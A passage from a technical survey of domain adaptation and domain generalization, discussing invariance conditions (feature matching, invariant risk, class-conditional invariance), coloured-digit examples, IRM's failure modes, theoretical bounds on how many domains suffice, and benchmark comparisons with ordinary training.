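| λ_rep = 0.01 | 72.65% | 73.12% | 72.97% |

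The default weights gave 70.23%, which is worse than DANN and IRM and only one point better than no adaptation. The 73.12% in the main comparison is the best result in this grid. Since the paper describes no similar search for the baselines, LIRR's lead of 0.9 points over DANN may partly reflect tuning.

Weaker feature matching improved accuracy in every column. Reducing λ_rep from 1 to 0.01 raised it by 2.2 to 2.4 points, while changing λ_risk never made a difference of more than 1.5 points. Matching features may lower accuracy on this pair, perhaps because the label frequencies differ. The adversarial term may also make training unstable when its weight is large. The grid has no row with λ_rep = 0, so it does not show whether a little matching is better than none.

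### Adding compression

The invariant information bottleneck of Li, Shen and colleagues is a method for domain generalization and has no feature-matching term. Its goal is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − λ I(D;Y|Z) − β I(X;Z)

The first two terms reward features that predict the label in the same way in every training domain. The third penalises I(X;Z), the total information the features keep about the input. Li, Shen and colleagues add it because a misleading feature can, by chance, have a stable relation to the label across the training domains and so pass the invariance test. Keeping such a feature alongside a reliable one increases I(X;Z), and therefore the penalty.

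To limit this information, the method adds random noise to the features. Each input x then produces a distribution p(z|x), which the method compares with a fixed reference distribution r(z):

E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ] = I(X;Z) + KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) )

The left side is an upper bound on I(X;Z), so lowering it tightens the limit on how much information Z keeps about X. The method estimates I(D;Y|Z) with the difference L_i − L_d, as LIRR does. Li, Shen and colleagues describe the resulting objective as a lower bound on their goal, but the bound can fail when f_d predicts poorly, because the estimate of I(D;Y|Z) is then too small.

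Compression penalises a reliable feature as much as a misleading one of the same size. In the coloured digits described earlier, colour and the digit's group (0–4 or 5–9) each take one bit. Across the two training environments, colour carries 0.39 bits of information about the label and the digit's group only 0.19. The invariance term has to outweigh this 0.20-bit advantage, but I(D;Y|Z) for colour is only 0.014 bits because the two environments are so similar. The digit's group therefore scores better on the objective only if λ is greater than about 14. Li, Shen and colleagues used values of λ between 1 and 100 in their experiments on real data.

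One test of the bottleneck method used a version of this problem with ten digits and ten colours. Each digit always had its own colour in one training environment and usually did in the other, while colours in the test images were random. On the test images, ordinary training reached 11.2% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, while IRM reached 58.0% and the bottleneck 74.2%. On small photographs with added coloured lines that partly gave away the class, ordinary training reached 65.6%, IRM 42.7% and the bottleneck 71.0%.

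Li, Shen and colleagues also removed the invariance term or the compression term to measure how much each contributes. The tables for the digits and the photographs list the same test accuracies for these two variants, 69.52% and 66.93%. At least one pair is probably a copying error, so the tables do not reliably show each term's contribution.

On rotated digits with a linear classifier, raising the weight λ from 1 to 100 left accuracy at about 95%, but raising the weight β from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut it to 61%, apparently because too much compression removes information the classifier needs. Across seven standard datasets, the bottleneck averaged 64.9% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for DANN, 63.2% for ordinary training and 62.0% for IRM.

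### Measurements in recent work

Training on an estimate of a mismatch is different from checking afterwards whether the mismatch fell. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, made such a check for a method that generates extra training data for industrial tables. Using a neural network as the estimator, they measured how much information the features carry about the domain and about the label. On simulated data about the wear of jet engines, they report:

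| Representation | Information about the domain | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary generative model | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Their method | 0.28 | 0.66 |

The first column is I(D;Z), and the second is I(Z;Y). The values in the second column cannot all be exact if they describe the same examples, because features computed from an input cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. The estimator probably detects label information more easily in the learned features. If so, part of the fall in the first column could also come from the estimator, since domain information may still be present in those features but harder to detect.

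Cao and colleagues penalized the variance of the loss across groups of training examples and did not measure I(D;Y|Z). They acknowledge that this penalty equalizes only the expected losses, not the label distributions. In single runs on the engine data, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 reduced the prediction error from 111.5 to 107.6. Five runs at a weight of 1 averaged 108.7, about the same as the single runs at weights of 0.5, 2 and 10. The penalty seems to help, but its exact weight matters little.

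To measure invariance in language models, Cheng and colleagues had another language model rewrite each of a set of reasoning problems for mathematics, medicine, law and science while preserving its logical structure. Their Logical Consistency Score is the spread of the model's internal features across the four versions of a problem, averaged over problems, so a lower score means more consistent features. The score was 0.142 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.031 after their training method, which weakens updates on which the four domains disagree. On one reasoning benchmark, accuracy on problems unlike the training data rose from 65.1% to 79.4%.

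This score measures the features, not the rule that connects them to the answer, so it is closer to I(D;Z) than to I(D;Y|Z). It is stricter than ordinary feature matching because it compares versions of the same problem rather than only overall distributions. If the versions also share an answer, features that match in this way cannot swap the classes as the sliding map does. However, the score depends on the scale of the features, so dividing them all by 2.14 would lower it from 0.142 to 0.031 without making the model more consistent.

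Other work from 2026 tracks different quantities. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) uses the uncertainty about the target's labels that remains given the features. This is the lowest log loss possible in the target, and it can be low even when the source and target have opposite labelling rules. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) estimates the compression term I(X;Z) as the difference between two separately fitted entropies, so the estimate can be too high or too low, as it can for L_i − L_d. None of these studies measures I(D;Y|Z), the mismatch that determines whether a predictor fitted to the source gives the right probabilities in the target.

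## Does invariance across training domains hold in a new one?

A condition met across the training domains may not hold in a new one. In domain generalization, the learner must assume that it does, because it has no examples from the target. Federici and colleagues show how this assumption can fail with a classifier for cows and camels. In every training location, all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. If the two animals are also equally common in each location, the background's overall distribution, its distribution within each class and its relation to the label are the same in every training location, so it meets all three invariance conditions exactly. A model that relies on the background will still mistake a camel on grass for a cow. Increasing the weight of an invariance penalty would not help, because the training data contain no mismatch to penalise.

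### Two bounds on the shift to a new domain

Let D again be the source (training) or target (test), and let E be the observed environment of an example, such as the hospital or camera it came from. The training data usually cover several environments. Proposition 4 of Federici and colleagues applies when the selection of examples for training depends only on E and independent noise, as when a study uses scans from some hospitals and not others. Then

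I(D;Y|Z) ≤ I(E;Y|Z)

The left side is the concept shift between training and test. The proof adds E to the left side, which can only increase it, and splits the result with the chain rule:

I(D;Y|Z) ≤ I(D,E;Y|Z) = I(E;Y|Z) + I(D;Y|Z,E)

The last term is zero, because once the environment is known, only noise determines whether an example is in the training data.

Proposition 5 covers selection that also depends on the label, as when a hospital contributes mostly scans of sick patients. It uses class-conditional invariance and adds a term for the change in label frequencies:

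I(D;Y|Z) ≤ I(D;Y) + I(E;Z|Y)

The proof starts from I(D;Y|Z) ≤ I(D;Y,Z) = I(D;Y) + I(D;Z|Y), then bounds I(D;Z|Y) by I(E;Z|Y) using the reasoning of Proposition 4. If the label frequencies are the same in training and test, class-conditional invariance therefore implies no concept shift.

Both bounds include the test environments, which the learner cannot observe. If each environment belongs entirely to training or entirely to test, and there is only one test environment, the chain rule gives

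I(E;Y|Z) = I(D;Y|Z) + w_S I_S(E;Y|Z)

where w_S is the share of the data used for training and I_S is computed on the training data alone. The bound in Proposition 4 therefore contains the very quantity it is meant to limit, and the learner can measure only the other part. For colour in the coloured digits described earlier, I(E;Y|Z) is 0.42 bits, of which 0.41 are the shift to the test environment and 0.01 the disagreement between the training environments. Federici and colleagues state the missing assumption explicitly: if the condition holds in the training data, it must also hold in all the data.

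In the original coloured digits, exact invariance across the training environments happens to carry over to the test environment. At any feature value, the odds of label 1 are a ratio of two linear functions of the rate at which colour agrees with the label. If that ratio is the same at the two training rates, 90% and 80%, it is the same at every rate, including the test environment's 10%. In the cow and camel example, the background always agrees with the label in training, so there is no second rate at which to compare the odds.

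### Three versions of the coloured digits

Federici and colleagues built two variants of the coloured digits to separate the conditions. Colour agrees with the label at the same rates in all three versions, which differ in what else the environment affects:

- **Original:** The environment affects only the colour, and the digit determines the chances of each label, as described earlier.
- **Changed digits:** The digits from 0 to 4 make up 60% of one training environment, 20% of the other and 50% of the test environment. The label depends on the digit as before.
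- **Changed labels:** Label 0 makes up 60% of one training environment, 20% of the other and 50% of the test environment. The digit now depends on the label: 75% of examples with label 1 show a digit from 5 to 9, as do 25% of those with label 0.

In both variants, the first training environment supplies three times as many examples as the second, so the two labels are equally common in the pooled training data, as in the test data. In all three versions, the digit alone predicts the label the same way in training and test, so it is the feature a learner should keep. The table gives the mismatches between the two training environments in bits.

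| Version | Feature | Feature mismatch I(E;Z) | Disagreement I(E;Y\|Z) | Class-conditional mismatch I(E;Z\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | Colour | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Changed digits | Digit | 0.091 | 0 | 0.069 |
| Changed digits | Colour | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Changed labels | Digit | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Changed labels | Colour | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.010 |

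(For colour with changed digits, the paper prints a feature mismatch ten times smaller than 0.009 bits, but its other figures and the chain rule give 0.009.)

Requiring the same label distribution given the features in every domain, I(E;Y|Z) = 0, selects the digit in the original version and in the version with changed digits. With changed labels, no feature can meet this requirement, informative or not, and the digit violates it slightly more than colour does. Class-conditional invariance selects the digit in the original version and with changed labels. With changed digits, it favours colour, whose mismatch is only 0.011 bits.

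The test losses below follow from the same probabilities. "Matched features" are the most informative features, possibly randomised, whose distribution is exactly the same in both training environments.

| Predictor | Original | Changed digits | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.99 bits | 2.20 bits | 2.20 bits |
| Matched features | 2.49 bits | 2.21 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Constant guess of one half | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
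| Digit alone | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |

Matching features increases the loss in the original version, where the best matched feature is colour, and makes almost no difference in the version with changed digits. In the version with changed labels, it reduces the loss compared with ordinary training, but only because it leaves the features with about 0.015 bits of information about the label. It doesn't do better than a constant guess in any version.

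Choosing wrongly between the other two conditions also increases test loss. With changed digits, the most informative class-conditionally invariant features still mostly follow the colour. Their test loss is 1.65 bits, lower than with ordinary training but well above that of a constant guess.

### Matching the condition to the cause

The two variants differ in the direction of cause and effect between digit and label. With changed digits, the environment affects the digit, which determines the probability of each label, while with changed labels this order is reversed. In the original version, both directions produce the same data, so both conditions work.

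Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, generalize this. They consider domains in which some hidden factor affects the input and is correlated with the label but does not affect it. Their main example is a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from 11 clinics in Thailand. The lighting in the room affects the photograph but not the disease. Staff might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, which would link lighting to disease, and the strength of that link can vary between clinics. A feature is stable in their sense if its value would have been the same under different lighting. For example, a damaged blood vessel is still damaged in a darker photograph.

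Wang and Veitch prove that domains of this kind must have one of three causal structures, and that stable features meet a different condition in each:

| Structure | Example | Condition that stable features meet |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Eye disease and a photograph of the retina | Class-conditional invariance |
| Some inputs cause the label and others result from it | Disease and a large set of medical tests | Invariant risk |
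| A hidden cause affects both the label and the misleading factor | Whether readers find a product review helpful | Matched features |

In the review example, the misleading factor is how upbeat the writer is. Upbeat people may write more upbeat reviews and judge reviews more kindly, and they may be more common among book buyers than electronics buyers. The stable part of the text then has the same distribution for both products, but readers may judge the same text differently. Matching feature distributions is therefore the right condition for finding stable features here, but it does not guarantee accurate predictions. Invariant risk gives a stronger result when the medical tests include causes of the disease, because one predictor is then optimal in every domain. When the label causes the features, the optimal predictor changes only if the label frequencies change.

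Stable features meet the condition for their structure, but other features can too, as the background does for cows and camels. Enforcing the condition for the wrong structure can even make a model rely more on the misleading factor.

The choice can be hidden in routine data preparation. Wang and Veitch report that IRM users often balance the label frequencies within each domain, frequently without documenting it. With changed labels, balancing removes the digit's disagreement of 0.069 bits, so IRM's condition becomes the right one. With changed digits, balancing creates a disagreement, because digits from 5 to 9 would then have label 1 in 79% of cases in one training environment and 62% in the other. In a simplified version of the coloured digits, Wang and Veitch found that IRM failed when the label frequencies differed between domains.

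Data augmentation avoids this choice. If one could alter each training photograph to show every possible kind of lighting, and require the same features for all the versions, the features would be stable under any of the three structures. But augmentation requires knowing the misleading factors in advance, and an alteration can change the label, as when recolouring a photograph of a bird may turn it into a picture of another species. Wang and Veitch leave open how often real domains have the stable structure that their theory assumes.

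### A suitable condition with an unsuitable method

A method can fail even when it uses the right condition. Federici and colleagues imposed each condition directly on the colour and digit, and compared the results with those of neural networks trained on the images. On the original digits, most of the networks came close to the direct results. With changed digits, IRM ended far from the best solution, even though its condition selects the digit. With changed labels, the same happened to CDANN, a domain-adversarial method whose domain classifier also receives the true label.

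They suggest two reasons for IRM's trouble. Its penalty can be zero when the label distributions differ, as in the white-fur example, and the penalty's gradient quickly became too small to change the features much. Larger batches made the gradient less noisy but no larger. CDANN's trouble came from unstable adversarial training. Training the domain classifier for more steps per feature update improved stability and performance, but the computation needed for training grows in proportion. The main experiments used 64 steps. A convolutional network gave similar results to the simpler network used in the main experiments, so the architecture does not seem responsible.

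IRM also did badly with changed labels, but optimising its objective better would not have fixed this, because no features meet its condition there. Researchers cannot tell these two kinds of failure apart from benchmark accuracy, but they can with the coloured digits, because they can compute the best solution for each condition exactly.

### One domain for each misleading feature

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study how many training domains IRM needs. In their model, nature first draws a label y, which is 1 or −1 with the same probabilities in every domain. It then draws two groups of features from normal distributions:

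invariant features: mean y·μ_c, variance σ_c²

environmental features: mean y·μ_e, variance σ_e²

The values μ_c and σ_c² are the same in every domain, while μ_e and σ_e² vary. The learner has unlimited data from each training domain and could in principle recover both groups of features from the input it observes. The goal is a predictor that uses all the invariant features and none of the environmental ones.

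If the input is a linear function of the features and the learner uses linear features, IRM finds this predictor, except in special cases, when there are more training domains than environmental features. If there are no more domains than environmental features and the means are linearly independent, a predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error.

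For example, suppose there are two environmental features and one invariant feature, each with variance 1. The invariant feature has mean y, and the labels are equally common.

| Domain | Mean of first environmental feature | Mean of second environmental feature | Accuracy using their sum | Accuracy using the invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2y | 0 | 92% | 84% |
| Training 2 | 0 | 2y | 92% | 84% |
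| New | −2y | 0 | 8% | 84% |

The environmental features each behave differently in the two training domains, but their sum has mean 2y and variance 2 in both. The sum therefore meets all three invariance conditions in training and predicts the label better than the invariant feature does, but its predictions are wrong 92% of the time in the new domain. If the new domain had been a third training domain, no combination of the environmental features would have had the same relation to the label in all three, and IRM would have had to ignore them.

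Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement is weaker than the one in the original work on IRM, and they prove that no weaker requirement would suffice in their model. It is still hard to meet, because with three training domains, three environmental features are enough to make the method fail, and a photograph could easily contain many more. The model also makes learning easier by assuming unlimited data and fixed label frequencies.

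When the features can be nonlinear, having enough training domains no longer guarantees invariance in a new one. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features for inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. Suppose there are 100 environmental features, each with variance 1, so that a typical example lies about 10 units from its class mean. The predictor ignores these features inside a ball of radius 14.1 around each class mean in each training domain. Fewer than 4 in a million training examples fall outside the balls, so the predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one in training, and its IRM penalty is close to zero. If there are three training domains and the class means of a new domain are at least 20 units from all the training means, fewer than one in ten million of the new domain's examples fall inside the balls.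 On nearly all of them, the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training, and if the relationship between the environmental features and the label is reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

This result shows that the penalty does not rule out a bad predictor, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend both results to related methods, including V-REx. They conclude that in the nonlinear case, invariant prediction needs training domains that roughly cover the possible new ones, and that ordinary training should then do about as well.

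### How many domains and examples are enough

One way to define coverage precisely is to treat domains as random draws from a population, such as all the hospitals in a country. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume only that some predictor in the chosen family has reasonably low error in every domain. The goal is to learn a predictor whose error is below a threshold τ in all but a small share γ of new domains.

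For a finite family of predictors, we can calculate a sufficient number of training domains. A predictor that fails in more than 10% of domains has less than a 0.9ⁿ chance of succeeding in all n randomly chosen training domains. With 1,000 predictors and 94 training domains, the chance that any such predictor succeeds in all 94 is below 5%. This assumes enough examples to measure each error accurately.

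For infinite families, Dwork and colleagues replace the number of predictors with the *domain shattering dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of domains such that, however the set is split into two groups, some predictor in the family has an error below τ − α in every domain of the first group and above τ in every domain of the second. The number of training domains needed is proportional to this dimension, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the required accuracy. The dimension is at most of the order of d·log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension of the family, and it can be much smaller when the domains are similar. Their learning method minimises the largest error in any training domain and does not require invariant features.

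Random sampling of domains is a strong assumption if the new domain is a rural clinic and all the training data come from large research hospitals. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops this assumption and lets an adversary choose both the training domains and the target. No absolute guarantee is then possible, since the training domains could all be identical and the target completely different. The paper instead considers all predictors whose error is at most β in every training domain, and requires the learned predictor to do nearly as well in the target as the worst of them does there.

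The coloured digits show how weak this guarantee can be. Suppose β is 25%. Predicting from the digit gives an error of 25% in each training environment of the original version, and predicting from colour gives errors of 10% and 20%, so both rules qualify. The guarantee then allows a target error of about 90%, the colour rule's error there. A training environment with reversed colours would exclude that rule and make the guarantee useful.

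Even this relative guarantee can require many examples. If some predictor has an error of at most α in each of k training domains, the total number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

β/(β − α)² · k(d + log(1/δ))

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. If the comparison also includes predictors that exceed β in a share γ of the training domains, 1/γ replaces k. For example, with α = 5%, β = 10%, d = 100 and 50 domains, the main term falls from about 200,000 examples to 40,000 if predictors may fail in 10% of the domains. The cost is a weaker guarantee, because the worst predictor in the larger set may do worse in the target.

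Dwork and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a labelled sample from the target does not reduce the number of source examples needed until the target sample is nearly large enough to learn from on its own. In some problems, though, a few target labels do help. In the two-interval example, a single one is enough to distinguish the sliding map from the reflecting one.

### Invariances that only some domains share

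More training domains can expose misleading features, but they also make invariance harder to satisfy. Theorem 3.4 of *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* states that the most information about the label that exactly class-conditionally invariant features can carry does not rise as domains are added. If the information is measured on the same examples throughout, this follows because features that are invariant across five domains are also invariant across any three of them, so adding domains can only remove candidates.

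Losing this information may help. For example, adding an environment with reversed colours to the coloured digits would remove colour from the features and improve predictions in new domains. The loss is harmful if a feature is reliable in the target domain but not in some of the training domains. The paper's method therefore gives the model several small networks, called experts, and learns which expert to use for each input. It then matches features within each class only between domains that use the same expert.

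One experiment on rotated and coloured digits increased the number of training domains while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Accuracy first rose and then fell. The accuracy of CORAL, which matches the means and correlations of the features across all domains, fell from its peak by 2.6 percentage points with the weakest matching and 7.9 points with the strongest. The new method's accuracy fell by 1.9 points. This fits the claim that matching across all domains can become too restrictive, although each domain also had fewer examples as the number of domains grew.

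An experiment on PACS, a collection of images in different styles, kept the network the same and changed only which domains were matched:

| Matching | Accuracy in the unseen domain |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| All domains | 87.1% |
| Randomly chosen pairs | 87.0% |
| Pairs chosen by the experts | 89.0% |
| Pairs chosen by the experts, with penalties on how inputs are assigned | 90.9% |

Choosing which pairs to match avoided the harm of matching every domain, but on its own it did no better than no matching. It did better only with added penalties that favor assigning each input clearly to one expert and using all the experts about equally.

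### Comparisons with ordinary training

The same paper compares methods on four image collections from DomainBed, a standard set of tests for domain generalization. Each test holds out one domain and trains a model on the others. The table gives average accuracy in the held-out domains.

| Method | Network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 59.8% |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 58.1% |
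| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 60.8% |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 61.9% |
| Ordinary training | DeiT-S | 61.9% |
| GMoE, an earlier mixture of experts | DeiT-S | 64.2% |
| Experts with selective matching | DeiT-S | 66.2% |

CORAL did worse than ordinary training on all four collections. Fishr, which regularises the gradients during training, did slightly better on all four. SAGM, the best method on ResNet-50, looks for solutions that are insensitive to small changes in the network's weights and does not match features. It beat ordinary training by 2.1 points, the same amount that ordinary training gained from switching to the DeiT-S network. The last row shows a clear improvement, but about half of it comes from GMoE rather than the new form of invariance.

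Other recent papers also cite evidence that well-tuned ordinary training competes with specialised methods. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) traces this pattern to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found in 2021 that well-tuned ordinary training outperformed many specialised methods on image benchmarks. Later work found much the same on WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts, and in federated learning, where the data stay on separate devices. The paper also cites a comparison on ten datasets in which adding unlabelled data often failed to improve on strong ordinary training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives the 2021 result as the reason for its own benchmark of models that combine several kinds of input. *Rural Readiness* cites a 2025 study that found carefully tuned ordinary training highly competitive.

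Invariance may still be useful despite these results. Wang and Veitch point out that in many benchmark tasks the label causes the features, while the methods tested often enforce a condition meant for a different causal structure. Invariance should also help most when a feature's relation to the label reverses in the held-out domain, and benchmarks may contain few such features.

Without target data, researchers often choose the penalty's weight by accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. In the original coloured digits, this would favour models that rely on colour rather than the digit, because colour predicts the training labels better. A method could therefore learn a predictor that works better in the new domain at one weight and still lose the comparison because researchers selected a different weight.
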